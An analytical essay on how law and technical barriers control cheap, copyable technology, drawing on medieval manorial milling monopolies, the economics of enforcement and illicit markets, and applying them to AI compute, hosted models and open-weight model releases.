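# Legal Chokepoints and Technical Barriers in the Control of Cheap Technology

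## What makes a technology cheap to copy and who can still control it

Rulers have used law to keep some technologies in few hands even though ordinary households or small workshops could afford to copy them. Milling in medieval England is an early example. A hand mill, or quern, is a pair of small stones that one person can turn at home to grind grain into flour. After the Peasants' Revolt of 1381, royal officials in Kent listed the goods of men convicted of treason and valued most hand mills at 12 to 24 pence, according to lists in *The Material Culture of English Rural Households* (Jervis and colleagues, 2023). John Baudry of Snodland had one, though all his goods together were worth only 42 pence. Walsham-le-Willows' *Walsham's Two Medieval Windmills* puts the average day's pay in medieval Walsham, a Suffolk village, at 3 pence, so a hand mill was worth about four to eight days' work.

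The Kent owners broke no rule, but tenants on many manors elsewhere owed "suit of mill", a duty to grind their grain at the lord's mill and leave part of it as a toll. The lord's own court enforced this duty. Mills Archive's *Medieval mills and milling* reports that at Chalgrave in Bedfordshire in 1290, Richard of Sharnbrook had to pay 6 pence and Alice, daughter of William Brid, 3 pence for failing to use the lord's mill. It also reports that the court of St Albans Abbey confiscated four hand mills at a single sitting in the thirteenth century.

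So a tenant could afford the tool, but a court could still take it away. Governments later tried to control printing presses, radio transmitters, encryption software and drugs in similar ways, with very different results. They now face the question of control again with artificial intelligence (AI), where a finished system can be a file that anyone with enough disk space can copy.

### Chokepoints, barriers and gatekeepers

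A *legal chokepoint* is a person, place, object or transaction that most users depend on, so the law can reach them all by regulating it. The lord's mill is an example, since a village might have hundreds of people and one mill. A *technical barrier* is anything apart from law that makes a technology hard to reproduce, such as its cost, the scale it needs, scarce know-how, or a lock built into the product. A *gatekeeper* is a third party whom the law makes responsible for stopping other people's violations. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) described such parties as neither the main wrongdoers nor the main beneficiaries of misconduct, but perhaps able to prevent it. Examples include accountants whose clients commit fraud and pharmacists who have to turn away forged prescriptions.

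Most real controls combine legal and technical barriers. Grinding by hand was slow, heavy work, so many households would have taken their grain to a water mill even without a court forcing them to, and few could have built a water mill of their own. The court closed off the remaining alternatives. Bartels (2012) recounts in *Hand-Mills to Wind Turbines* that on some manors the miller could keep the grain or flour of a tenant caught on the way to a rival mill, which gave him a good reason to watch for violations.

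When a technology is both legally restricted and hard to make, it is difficult to tell how much the law achieved. President Kennedy predicted that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study (Vermeer, 2024), counts ten that have ever acquired them, out of dozens that could have, and treats this as a success for the treaties and inspections. That is probably partly right, but a bomb also takes enormous resources and materials that are very hard to produce, so we cannot tell from the count how much of the restraint came from the treaties and how much from the difficulty.

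Technical barriers often create legal chokepoints. If only three firms in the world can make a component, a regulator has only three firms to deal with. But *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, cautions that a large share of production does not necessarily bring power over prices if new producers can enter easily. Similarly, a rule imposed on a dominant supplier restricts its customers only as long as nobody can set up a rival supplier beyond the rule's reach.

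### Four questions to ask of any control

1. **What does the rule act on?** It may be the tool itself (a hand mill), the maker (a printer), an ingredient (a chemical needed for a drug), a transfer (sending software abroad) or a use (transmitting on a radio frequency). Rules on use leave the technology in people's hands and punish what they do with it. Rules on tools and ingredients try to keep it from them in the first place.
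2. **How visible is a violation?** A working radio transmitter gives itself away to anyone with the right receiver. Someone who copies a file at home gives no outward sign at all.
3. **How many parties must the enforcer watch?** Watching one mill is easy. Watching every kitchen that might have a quern in it is a different job, even though the rule is the same.
4. **What can people use instead?** A tenant might go to the mill in the next village. Someone refused the best AI model might make do with the second best, and whether that matters depends on what they wanted it for.

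These questions overlap with a better-known list. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued that the chips used for AI suit regulation for four reasons. Large installations are detectable because they take up data centres and draw a great deal of power. Chips are excludable, meaning a seller can keep them from a buyer. Regulators can measure computing power. A handful of companies dominate key steps of chip production. The list doesn't include substitutes, which the paper discusses as a limitation because better algorithms may get the same result from fewer chips, and a small specialised model may be dangerous without needing many chips. Substitutes deserve their own question because a control can do well on every other count and still fail when people find another way to get what they want.

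### Goods and files

When the St Albans court took a hand mill, a household lost the use of it. Economists call such goods *rival*, meaning that one person's use denies the thing to another. A file is not rival, because someone can copy it with no loss of quality while the original holder keeps it. Confiscating one copy therefore does very little if others exist.

Sastry and colleagues base much of their case on this difference. Data, algorithms and trained models are non-rival and easy to share, which makes them inherently hard to control, while chips are objects that somebody has to manufacture and ship. Vermeer reaches a similar view from history. Governments protect intangible things with tools such as official secrecy and intellectual property law, which Vermeer considers often necessary but not sufficient. The regimes that worked mostly focused on physical things that inspectors could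 monitor. Even with nuclear weapons, leaked secrets could not be made secret again, and the controls that lasted were on fissile material, weapons tests and delivery systems.

A control on goods can tolerate some leakage, but a control on a file may not survive a single leak if the recipient publishes it. The number of holders therefore matters much more for a file. If *n* people each hold a copy of a secret file, and each has an independent chance *p* of leaking it in a given year, the chance that nobody leaks it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1 per cent, that chance is about 90 per cent for ten holders, 37 per cent for a hundred and less than 1 per cent for five hundred. If the five hundred held machines instead, and each had the same 1 per cent chance of passing one on illegally, about five machines would go astray and the control would still be 99 per cent effective. Real holders are neither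 independent nor equally careless, so these figures are only illustrative.

### How developers make, store and run an AI model

Most current AI models are neural networks. Such a model consists of a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, which a fairly short program uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. In *training*, the developer chooses a design, runs huge amounts of text or other data through it, and has the computer repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the outputs. *Inference* is running the finished model on an input, with the weights unchanged.

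Training and running an AI model both take *compute*, the field's word for computing work or the capacity to do it. Training a leading model takes a great deal of compute in one concentrated effort, often on thousands of specialised chips in one data centre. It also takes data, good algorithms and people who know how to combine them. After training, the developer can run many copies of the model at once.

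The ability to enforce controls on a model depends most on whether its weights have left the provider's computers. With a *hosted model*, the weights stay there and users send requests over the internet. With an *open-weight model*, anyone may download them. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) sets a fairly strict standard for the term: the developer must supply the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model works on), a full account of the model's design and enough code to run it. Many releases fall somewhere in between, since developers can open or close the code, the data and the weights separately, as the OECD points out in *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*.

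Once a model has been trained, copying it costs next to nothing. A model with nine billion weights, which is small by current standards, takes up about 18 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Downloading it over a home connection of 100 megabits per second takes roughly 24 minutes. A model with a trillion weights would need about two terabytes, which still fits on a drive from an ordinary electronics shop. The person who downloads it pays nothing towards the chips, electricity and salaries that went into training.

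Someone who copies a trained model avoids the cost of training it but still has to pay to run it. A model with a trillion weights is useless on a laptop, and serving thousands of users, or running thousands of copies at once, takes a lot of hardware. The cost of inference therefore remains a technical barrier, though it is much lower for small models and falls as chips and algorithms improve.

Developers also cannot recall a model's weights once they have released them, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses. They cannot rely on built-in safeguards either. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that users can bypass these with cleverly worded requests ("jailbreaking") or remove them by fine-tuning, a short round of extra training. Hosting a model instead of releasing its weights does little to stop others from building something similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*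 put the lead of the best closed models over the best open-weight ones at less than a year.

A single AI system can therefore go through three stages, each controlled differently. During training, it depends on a building full of chips, which is large, expensive and hard to hide. While the system is hosted, one company controls all access to the weights and can refuse requests, keep records or shut the service down. Once the developer publishes the weights, the system is a file that others can copy and the developer can't recall.

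### Two opposite worries

People who favour controls worry mainly about spread. If a tool lets one person seriously harm many, every additional holder adds to the risk. CFG's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* relays a warning that future open-weight releases are likely to help even moderately skilled people carry out cyberattacks or biological experiments. Nobody can take a release back, so by the time there is proof of harm, it is too late to stop the spread. On this view, an unfair or clumsy control may still be worth having.

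The opposite worry is that control entrenches whoever holds it. In Bartels's reading of the history of milling, propertied people used their power to restrict popular access to the technology and profited privately from the restriction. Villagers could not own the mill in common even if they wanted to. Controllers may also sincerely believe that they are acting for everyone. President Truman spoke of Americans as "trustees of this new force" when only the United States had the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. For AI, Sastry and colleagues see a good deal of promise in regulating compute, but they list the centralisation of power among its risks and suggest leaving small-scale computing alone. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) goes further and argues that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect.

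Worries about misuse and worries about a controller's power can both be right about the same technology, and neither should be treated as a pretext for the other. Which should weigh more depends largely on how much damage a single careless or malicious user could do and how much a controller could extract from everyone else if they had no alternative. Hand mills are an easy case because a peasant grinding barley at home endangered nobody, and the main loser was the lord who missed his toll. The case for control is far stronger for a tool that could help someone start an epidemic, but so is the controller's temptation to keep that control. Much of the disagreement about AI is over where present and future models fall between these two cases, which the history of milling can't settle.

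### The trouble with choosing cases

Manorial mills, printing licences, radio licences, encryption export controls and drug schedules are worth studying together because law mattered in each of them. For the same reason, they cannot show how often such controls succeed. Estimating a success rate would require a list of every attempt by an authority to restrict a cheap technology, including the bans that everybody ignored and that historians have had little reason to write about. Nobody seems to have such a list. These five controls were important enough to leave a large literature, so they are a biased sample that probably favours controls that had some effect.

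Other writers on AI have the same difficulty. Vermeer picked nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy the way governments or scientists had handled them. That is a sensible reason, but it means the sample reflects what people in the AI debate had in mind. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw on the nuclear comparison and found that critics often reject the resulting proposals because the two technologies differ so much. Hatz still thinks such comparisons can inform policy. They can if they explain why a control worked, not just that it did, and the reader then checks whether the same conditions hold for AI. For example, inspectors could follow nuclear material because it was scarce and physical.

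The evidence within each case is also biased, because courts and agencies record the people they catch. At Walsham, the manor court fined tenants 2, 3 or 6 pence for taking their grain elsewhere than the lord's mill. Field walkers have found pieces of hand querns on many of the medieval sites there, and the village's historian suspects that the peasants had found a way round the rule. Some of those querns may have been legal, or older than the rule. But a short list of fines could mean either that the tenants obeyed or that most of the grinding was done at home, out of the court's sight.

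## How enforcement raises the price of evasion

A fine of 6 pence cost a Walsham tenant two days' pay. But if the court caught only one trip in twenty to a rival mill, the fine added 0.3 pence to the average trip, and a tenant who saved more than that in tolls or walking did better by breaking the rule. Economists base their theory of enforcement on calculations like this one. The theory gives a fair idea of what a control on physical goods can achieve and what it will cost, but it is badly wrong about files.

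### Punishment as a cost

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, assumed that people break a rule when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money on something else, rather than relying on theories of criminal character. The number of offences then depends on the chance of conviction, the size of the punishment, and a catch-all variable that includes what people can earn legally and how willing they are to break the law.

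Someone who cares only about the average loss will find a 10 per cent chance of a £100 fine as bad as a 1 per cent chance of a £1,000 fine. The rarer, heavier fine is cheaper for the state, which needs fewer police and judges to impose it. Becker thought this might be why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few criminals but punished them severely. But judges and juries may refuse to convict when they think a punishment is excessive. People with experience of the courts also tend to think that a higher chance of detection deters more than a harsher sentence.

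Becker looked for the policy that minimised the total of the harm from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them. Past some point, hiring another inspector costs more than the harm it prevents, so he did not think the state should try to catch everyone, and even a well-run control lets some violations through.

### The price of a smuggled good

*Risks and Prices* (Reuter and Kleiman, 1986) applied this kind of reasoning to people who sell illegal drugs for a living. *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) explains the idea by comparing dealers to miners and deep-sea divers, who earn more than people who do similar work in safer places. Dealers want extra money for the risk of prison and of injury by other criminals, and they pass the cost on to their customers.

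Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, turned this into a formula. Suppose a unit of a banned good costs *c* to produce and deliver, and the seller spends a further *A* on avoiding detection. With chance *q* the authorities seize the unit and impose a penalty *F*. (A prison term counts as the sum the seller would pay to avoid it.) Otherwise the seller gets the price *P*. On average, then, the seller takes in (1 − *q*)*P* and pays out *c* + *A* + *qF*. If sellers took in more than they paid out, others would join the trade, and if they took in less, some would leave. Competition therefore makes the two sides equal:

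(1 − *q*)*P* = *c* + *A* + *qF*

Dividing by 1 − *q* gives the break-even price:

*P* = (*c* + *A* + *qF*) / (1 − *q*)

For a good with *c* = 10, *A* = 0, *q* = 0.2 and *F* = 40, each unit sent costs 10 to supply and 8 in expected penalties, or 18 in all. Only four units in five arrive, so the price has to be 18 / 0.8 = 22.5. Of the 12.5 that the ban adds, 2.5 pays for replacing seized goods and 10 pays for penalties. Seizures alone raise the price fairly little here, because sellers send more to make up for them. Caulkins and Reuter calculate that if police seized a third of all drugs every year, dealers would ship 1.5 kilos for every kilo that users consumed.

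A seller makes 12.5 on a unit that gets through and loses 50 on one that doesn't. If the government doubles the penalty to 80, the price rises to 32.5 and the profit on a unit that gets through rises to 22.5. Heavier punishment therefore makes successful smugglers richer, as Becker and colleagues point out, and gives them more money to bribe officials.

Setting *A* at zero is unrealistic. Becker and colleagues include in *A* every extra cost of running an illegal business, such as the cost of having no courts to enforce contracts and of using clumsy methods that are harder to spot. Drug dealers, for example, dilute and package their goods by hand, which Caulkins and Reuter attribute to the risk of keeping machinery that the police might find. Sellers accept such costs because they lower *q*. Suppose spending 2 per unit on better hiding places halves the chance of seizure to 0.1. The price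 falls to (10 + 2 + 4) / 0.9, or about 17.8. Sellers who don't adapt will lose customers to those who do, so these adjustments offset some of the effect of any new enforcement.

The effect of enforcement on price also depends on where in the supply chain it occurs. Caulkins and Reuter imagine heroin that costs $50,000 a kilo at the US border and sells for the equivalent of $500,000 on the street. Better border policing raises the import price to $75,000. If later dealers just pass on the extra $25,000, the street price rises by about 5 per cent. If their costs grow with the value of what they handle, for instance because valuable stock attracts thieves, the street price could rise by 50 per cent, the same proportion as the import price. Reuter and Kleiman expected pressure on importers to have modest effects, but Caulkins and Reuter regard the question as open.

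The formula predicts that tougher enforcement will raise prices. For drugs, however, Pollack and Reuter (2014) found little evidence of this in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, although they concluded that a ban itself raises prices far above legal levels.

### What buyers do about it

A higher price helps the enforcer only if it changes what people buy. Economists measure this with the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by 1 per cent. Such a rise cuts purchases by about 0.5 per cent at an elasticity of −0.5, and by about 2 per cent at an elasticity of −2.

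Suppose people buy one kilo a week at the legal price of 10, and the ban raises the price to 22.5, which is 2.25 times as much. If the elasticity is the same at every price, the new quantity in kilos a week is 2.25 raised to the power of the elasticity.

| | Legal market | Ban, elasticity −0.5 | Ban, elasticity −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per kilo | 10 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Kilos bought | 1 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
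| Total spending | 10 | 15 | 4.4 |

The effect of the same enforcement depends on how elastic demand is. If demand is elastic, enforcement removes four-fifths of the trade and more than half of its revenue. If demand is inelastic, only a third of the trade disappears, and the illegal trade takes in 50% more revenue than the legal one did. Since competing sellers only break even, this revenue roughly equals the value of what the trade uses up in labour, lost goods and punishment. Becker and colleagues put the elasticity for illegal drugs at around −0.5, though estimates vary a good deal.

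They also worked out when a ban on an inelastic good is worth enforcing. At an elasticity of −0.5, each unit that enforcement removes from the market raises total spending by about the price of one unit. Society loses that amount in extra costs, and the user loses a unit worth about the same. So the harm the unit would have done to others must be more than twice its value to the user, before counting the cost of the police. A ban on a tool that could start an epidemic would easily meet this condition, but a ban on hand mills would not.

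Becker and colleagues prefer a tax where one is possible. If the government legalised the good in the example and taxed it at 12.5 a kilo, buyers would face the same price and buy the same 0.67 kilos. Producing them would cost 6.7, and the remaining 8.3 would go to the treasury instead of being used up in smuggling and punishment. The police would still have to deal with untaxed sellers, but those sellers would have a legal way to trade. The toll a lord took at his own mill was closer to this kind of tax than to a ban. The argument depends on legalisation itself not raising demand much, and Becker and colleagues admit that the evidence on this is unclear. A tax also doesn't help with a good that can do intolerable harm in one person's hands.

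High elasticity usually means that buyers have a substitute, which makes a ban cheap to enforce but not necessarily useful. A ban on a dangerous pesticide works if buyers switch to a safer one, but nobody is better off if they switch to one that is equally poisonous. Sales of the banned pesticide collapse either way, so an enforcer who counts only those sales would call both cases a success.

### When gatekeepers work

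Governments can raise *q* by hiring more inspectors or by making a third party that already deals with the violators turn them away. Kraakman called the penalty for failing to do so *gatekeeper liability*. Zittrain's *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (2006) sets out Kraakman's four conditions for using it. The misconduct should be serious and ordinary penalties unable to deter it, and the third party should have too little reason of its own to step in. The third party must also be able to stop the misconduct reliably, whatever alternatives the market offers the wrongdoers, and the law must be able to get it to detect violations at reasonable cost. In practice, the gatekeeper also needs to have something to lose.

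How easily a gatekeeper can spot violations depends on the job. Kraakman distinguished "bouncers", who turn people away on simple grounds, from "chaperones", who watch over a client through a long relationship. A pharmacist who refuses anyone without a prescription is a bouncer, while an accountant who has to judge whether a client's books are honest is a chaperone and needs far more knowledge and time.

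The law can also discourage a gatekeeper from monitoring its users. In the 1990s, two American courts decided whether online services were liable for defamatory messages that their users had posted. CompuServe was not liable because the court considered it a passive distributor with no reason to know what the material contained. The other court treated Prodigy, which advertised itself as a family service and screened its message boards, as a publisher. As Zittrain recounts, the court in the Prodigy case accepted that the company might respond by becoming more passive. Congress later overrode the ruling by statute.

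Threats work only on a gatekeeper that has something to lose. Becker and colleagues note that some illegal sellers are "judgment proof", meaning that they can't pay a large fine, so the state has to use prison or some other costly punishment. A bank or a large technology company can pay, and *The Challenge of Holding Big Business Accountable* refers to research suggesting that large companies are easier to govern because they are more visible and have more to lose in court and in reputation. American regulators already rely on such companies. Van Loo (2021), in *The New Gatekeepers*, gives two examples of companies acting under public mandate: Facebook monitors the privacy safeguards of app developers, and Citibank audits call centres for deceptive sales practices. A company that earned a large part of its income from violators would need a much bigger threat than one that gained little from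 them.

The hardest thing to judge in advance is often whether users can get around the gatekeeper. Researchers who traced how email spammers got paid found that three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled the payments for 95 per cent of the spam that advertised products. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) called this an important bottleneck, because spammers rarely changed banks and changing was costly. It also warned that spammers had recovered from major setbacks before, so a regulator would want to know how quickly they could find another bank.

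Gatekeepers burden people who have done nothing wrong. A firm that is penalized for serving violators but not for refusing honest customers will refuse too many honest customers. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, objects that gatekeeper theory has treated the people subject to gatekeepers mainly as possible wrongdoers and has largely neglected their rights, such as free expression and privacy. Private gatekeepers also don't owe the public the same duties that officials do.

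### One leak is enough

The price formula works because a smuggler has to get every kilo past the police, so the risk adds to the cost of each one, whereas a secret file has to get out only once. If each holder has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking the file each year, as in the earlier example, 20 holders have about an 18 per cent chance of at least one leak in a year and about 63 per cent over five years. With 1,000 holders, a leak within a year is practically certain. To bring their combined risk back down to 18 per cent a year, each holder's yearly chance of leaking would have to fall about fifty-fold, to about 1 in 5,000.

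Enforcement can still do a lot before a leak, because heavy penalties, background checks and good security all lower each holder's chance of leaking. But if someone publishes the file, *c* and *A* both fall close to zero, which leaves almost nothing in the formula. If the police caught one downloader in 10,000 and imposed the same penalty of 40, that would add 0.004 to the price of evasion.

A high price for the first copy of a file doesn't protect the rest. Suppose an insider would want a million pounds to risk leaking it. If smuggling a physical good cost that much per unit, hardly anyone would buy it. But one buyer can pay the million for a file and share it with a million others, at an average cost of about a pound each. The insider may not want money at all. Zittrain observes that large-scale copyright pirates once needed a business model, because mass copying and distribution took investment,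 whereas on the internet the same amount of copying could come from many small favours among friends and strangers. A penalty that works by making a business unprofitable does little to deter people who share files as a favour.

The gatekeepers may disappear as well. Grokster, which distributed file-sharing software, lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005, but Zittrain judged that the defeat had no practical effect on the distribution and use of such software. The newest systems of the time no longer needed a central website that a court could shut down. He expected regulators to press software developers to write programs that could be recalled or altered after installation.

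For AI, these calculations apply most directly to leaked or released model weights. The chips needed to run a large model are physical goods, so the ordinary price formula applies to smuggling them.

### Legitimacy, corruption and states

Becker's theory includes people's sense of whether a rule is fair only in its catch-all variable, although that sense affects nearly everything else. Neighbours who think a rule is unjust don't report each other, and jurors who agree don't convict, so the chance of punishment falls even if sellers spend nothing on avoidance. A rule that most people accept, by contrast, can work with very few inspectors.

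Corruption is harder to fit into the formula, which treats the chance of seizure as set by the government and something sellers can only try to avoid. In the worked example, a seller who bribed an official 3 per unit to let everything through could sell at 13 instead of the ordinary illegal price of 22.5. The seller could pay bribes of up to 12.5 per unit and still match that price. Raising the penalty to 80 would increase the maximum bribe to 22.5, so a harsher penalty also makes a corrupt official's cooperation more valuable to sellers.

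The formula describes a stable market, and new markets behave differently. If the number of sellers grows faster than the number of police, each seller's risk falls even as arrests rise. Caulkins and Reuter suspect that many drug markets can stabilize at either a small or a large size, and that enforcement is much better at keeping a small market small than at shrinking a large one. If the same is true of other goods, modest controls imposed early may achieve more than severe ones imposed later.

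Raising the price works least well against governments that buy through smugglers. A foreign state that wants a few thousand units of some equipment for its army or laboratories may buy just as many at three times the price. It can also protect its agents from punishment at home. If that reduces *F* to zero in the worked example, the price drops from 22.5 to 12.5, and seizure is the only risk the smuggler still faces. The enforcer then has to limit how many units get through, which is feasible only if the goods are too scarce for the buyer to replace those it loses.

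## Manorial mills and the duty to use them

A medieval lord usually owned the only machine in the village that could grind a sack of grain without hours of hard labour. Suit of mill, the duty of tenants to grind their grain at the lord's mill, turned that advantage into a monopoly. The miller kept a share of the grain, called *multure*, as payment.

Tolls ranged from one-thirtieth of the grain to one-tenth, according to Mills Archive, with the heavier tolls mostly in the north of England. The so-called Statute of Bakers, from the thirteenth century, allowed one-twentieth or one-twenty-fourth, depending on the strength of the stream. Bartels mentions cases where serfs paid one-thirteenth and free men one-twenty-fourth. The historian John Langdon, cited in Winter (2026), *Economics, politics, and custom at the country mill*, puts the normal rate in fourteenth-century southern England at one-sixteenth,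 or about 6 per cent of a household's grain.

### English custom and French *banalités*

Suit of mill was a local custom that no English statute had created, and if a lord let it lapse for a generation, his tenants might deny that it had ever existed. Richard Holt thought that only unfree tenants owed it, but Langdon found that free tenants often did too. According to Braddick and Winter's *Mill litigation in the equity side of the Exchequer c.1558 to 1815*, by the fourteenth century it more often covered everyone who lived in an area. John Fitzherbert wrote in the 1520s that tenants had to take grain grown on the lord's land to the lord's mill, but could have grain from the market ground wherever they got the best service.

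French lords had a wider set of monopolies, called *banalités* after the *ban*, a lord's power to command the people in his territory. These could cover mills, ovens and wine presses, and they varied by region. Around Lyon, compulsory milling had largely disappeared by the fourteenth century, while lords were still trying to keep their monopolies on ovens and grape presses. In New France, the French colony in what is now Canada, the mill was the main *banalité*. Settlers paid one-fourteenth of their grain, and a royal order of 1686 required lords to build mills or lose the monopoly. Settlers wanted mills, but in a thinly settled colony a lord might not think one worth building.

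Many versions of the custom limited how long a tenant had to wait. *Bans and Monopolies* (2010) quotes the thirteenth-century rules of Ramsey Abbey, which let peasants go elsewhere if they couldn't get their grain ground on the day they brought it. Winter puts the usual English limit at 24 to 48 hours. In eighteenth-century Brittany, tenants could be made to wait three days and nights at a watermill. These limits mattered because flour spoiled quickly, so people ground a little at a time and a slow mill could soon leave them without bread. Under them, a lord who let his mill fall apart also lost his monopoly until he repaired it.

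### How lords enforced the duty

Enforcement started with people who had a reason to look for violations. The miller lost his toll on every sack of grain that went elsewhere, and on some manors he could keep whatever he seized. According to Bartels, the lord could also take the tenant's horse for a repeat offence. At Sebourg in Hainaut, a county in the southern Low Countries, the lord received a fine of 10 sous and the arresting officer kept the bag and the flour. The officer could seize the flour only until the household began kneading it into dough.

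In England the next step was the manor court, where offenders were "at mercy", meaning they owed whatever sum the court set. At Walsham two men called affeerers set it, partly according to what the offender could afford. Robert Hawes, who held about 40 acres, had to pay 12 pence in 1393 for milling at Ashfield, while poorer neighbours paid 2 to 6 pence for similar offences. The Chalgrave fines of 1290 were about the same size. Mills Archive notes that some tenants deliberately paid such fines to use their own mill or a different one. In those cases the lord was in effect taxing the use of other mills instead of banning it.

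Courts could also confiscate hand mills, as the abbey's court did at St Albans. If hand mills there were worth about as much as those in Kent, losing one cost the owner much more than a typical fine. A 1356 statement of the customs of the King's Mills at Chester went further and barred everyone in the city from having "handmills to the prejudice of the said mills". Larger machines were easier to find. When John Chertsey set up an illegal horse mill in Watford in 1455, the Abbot of St Albans' bailiff soon seized its stones.

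The fight over hand mills at St Albans lasted more than a century. Victoria County History's *The city of St Albans* (1908) begins its account in 1274, when the townspeople refused to grind their grain or finish their coarse cloth at the abbot's mills. They appealed to Queen Eleanor, who was visiting, but the king's judges ruled against them the next year. They lost again in 1313–14, after insisting on having hand mills in their houses. In 1326 they besieged the abbey until the king ordered the sheriff to relieve it. A settlement the following year recognised them as burgesses, with their own court and seats in Parliament, but did not settle the dispute over milling.

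The next abbot, Richard Wallingford, saved money for a legal fight and won it. In 1332 the townspeople gave up their deed of liberties, their seal and their common chest, and agreed to pay £48 a year for permission to grind their own barley. That was 3,840 days' pay at the Walsham wage of 3 pence a day (240 pence to the pound).

The monastery at St Albans had paved with millstones taken in an earlier victory over the townspeople. *William Grindecobbe and the St Albans Uprising (1381)* (Crossley, 2025) recounts that rebels dug up the stones and smashed them in June 1381, during the Peasants' Revolt. A hostile chronicler added that they handed out the pieces like blessed bread after mass. The abbot allowed hand mills for a time, but the concession ended with the revolt. The authorities hanged fifteen men, including the rebels' leader, William Grindecobbe.

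St Albans was unusual, though, because its people wanted to govern their own town and claimed the right to grind where they liked as part of being free burgesses. Many of them would probably have fought the abbot over something else if he had given way on the mills.

### Did tenants need forcing?

The French historian Marc Bloch made conflicts like these central to his account of milling. He argued that lords invested in watermills and then forced peasants to use them, while the peasants held on to their hand mills. Winter groups Bloch with Pierre Dockès as historians who saw suit of mill as a pervasive tool of oppression. Holt replied that English courts recorded few violations and that many peasants would have chosen the watermill anyway, because grinding by hand took so much time and effort. Langdon found that the duty was widespread, but estimated that manorial mills made up only about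 40 per cent of the milling sector south of the Humber in the fourteenth century. The rest were tenant, town and domestic mills.

Few recorded violations could mean that lords barely enforced the rule, that they enforced it so well that hardly anyone dared break it, or that few people wanted to. The Walsham fines help to distinguish these explanations. Between 1316 and 1398, Walsham-le-Willows counts thirteen people charged with milling away from the lord's mill, plus Robert Hawes, or about one every six years. If only ten households were breaking the rule at any one time, each would have been fined about once in sixty years, and a 6-penny fine would have cost it an average of a tenth of a penny a year. So small a penalty is unlikely to have persuaded anyone to give up a useful hand mill.

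Seizing the grain was a much stronger deterrent. Suppose the lord's mill took one-sixteenth and a rival took one-twentieth. A tenant kept 15/16 of the grain at the lord's mill and 19/20 at the rival's, a gain of just over 1 per cent. If officers caught a fraction *p* of trips to the rival and took the whole sack, the tenant would break even when

(1 − *p*) × 19/20 = 15/16

which gives *p* = 1/76. Catching one trip in 76 would therefore have cancelled the gain, even before counting the extra walk. Someone who ground at home saved the whole toll, so officers would have had to catch one batch in 16, and they would have had to do it inside people's houses. Seizure could plausibly keep tenants away from rival mills, which they reached by road with a sack of grain, but it was much less likely to stop hand milling.

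The archaeology fits this. UK Flour Millers' *Milling through the ages* describes Sally Smith's work on Wharram Percy, a deserted Yorkshire village where two manorial mills claimed suit. Excavators found pieces of quern in several parts of the village, and Smith concluded that women there did a substantial amount of hand milling and so resisted the lords' authority every day. That may be right, but the fragments don't show whether the lords objected or what people were grinding. The Walsham historian points out that peasants ate much of their grain as pottage, a thick broth usually made with oats, which needed only rough crushing that a hand mill could easily do.

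A hand mill could also grind malt. In the 1720s, at Bovey Tracey in Devon, John Force charged 4 pence a bag to grind malt on his hand mill, or 2 pence if customers ground it themselves. People probably kept using hand mills where these worked well enough, and took their bread grain to the watermill because it saved them a lot of labour. On this evidence, Holt is closer to the truth than Bloch about bread flour. Bloch's account fits malt and barley better, since the people of St Albans would hardly have paid £48 a year for a right they didn't want.

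The Black Death killed more than a third of the population in the late 1340s, so mills lost customers. Recorded violations in England fell further, and many lords relaxed enforcement, though we might expect them to have tightened it if they had depended on compulsion for their income. Pressing tenants was now risky because they could find land and work elsewhere. At Walsham the lord leased out the mills, but the rent of one fell from 33 shillings and 4 pence in the late 1420s to 17 shillings in 1449, and by 1451 it was in ruins and nobody would take it. Tenants sometimes wanted the mill more than the lord did. In 1447 the people of Féron, in Hainaut, refused to pay their taxes until the lord got his mill working properly.

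### The duty returns to court

Lords took a renewed interest in the duty in the late sixteenth century, and many took their cases to the Court of Exchequer, a royal court that dealt with matters affecting the Crown's income. Braddick and Winter found 1,231 Exchequer cases about grain mills between 1558 and 1815. Just under 60 per cent of those that reached witness statements were about suit of mill. The number of mill cases reaching that stage peaked at 78 in the 1630s, fell to 10 in the 1710s and reached zero in the 1780s.

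Braddick and Winter explain the rise partly by inflation, which pushed lords to raise more revenue, and partly by population growth, which overloaded old mills and encouraged people to build new ones. In 1635 defendants at Great Torrington in Devon said that nearly half the town "would perish for want of bread" if everyone had to use the customary mills. The Crown also began selling its mills in 1608, with the right to suit written into the contracts, and buyers went to court to enforce the monopoly they had paid for.

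Winter traces one such dispute, at Bovey Tracey, over more than a century. In 1599 the Exchequer ordered the inhabitants to use the mills of their lord, Thomas Southcott, unless their grain had waited 24 hours. About sixty of them complained to the high sheriff of Devon, and their spokesman said they were "free borne but made bond slaves". Southcott won in court but sold the manor anyway, partly to escape the complaints. He later put his legal costs at £500, nearly ten years' rent from the mills at £52 a year. The Bovey millers estimated that rivals cost them between £2 10s and £13 6s 8d a year in lost tolls. Even at the higher figure, Southcott would have needed more than 37 years to recover his legal costs, although a lord who tolerated one rival could expect others.

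A later lord, William Stawell, won another ruling in 1691, then bought the main rival mills and demolished them. But when his successor asked the borough court to try people for grinding elsewhere, the local jury refused, and the court book for 1706 records the answer "we know noe such custome". One juror, Bartholomew Prowse, was a baker who had testified in 1689 that the lower toll at the rival mills saved him enough in a year to pay the rent on his house.

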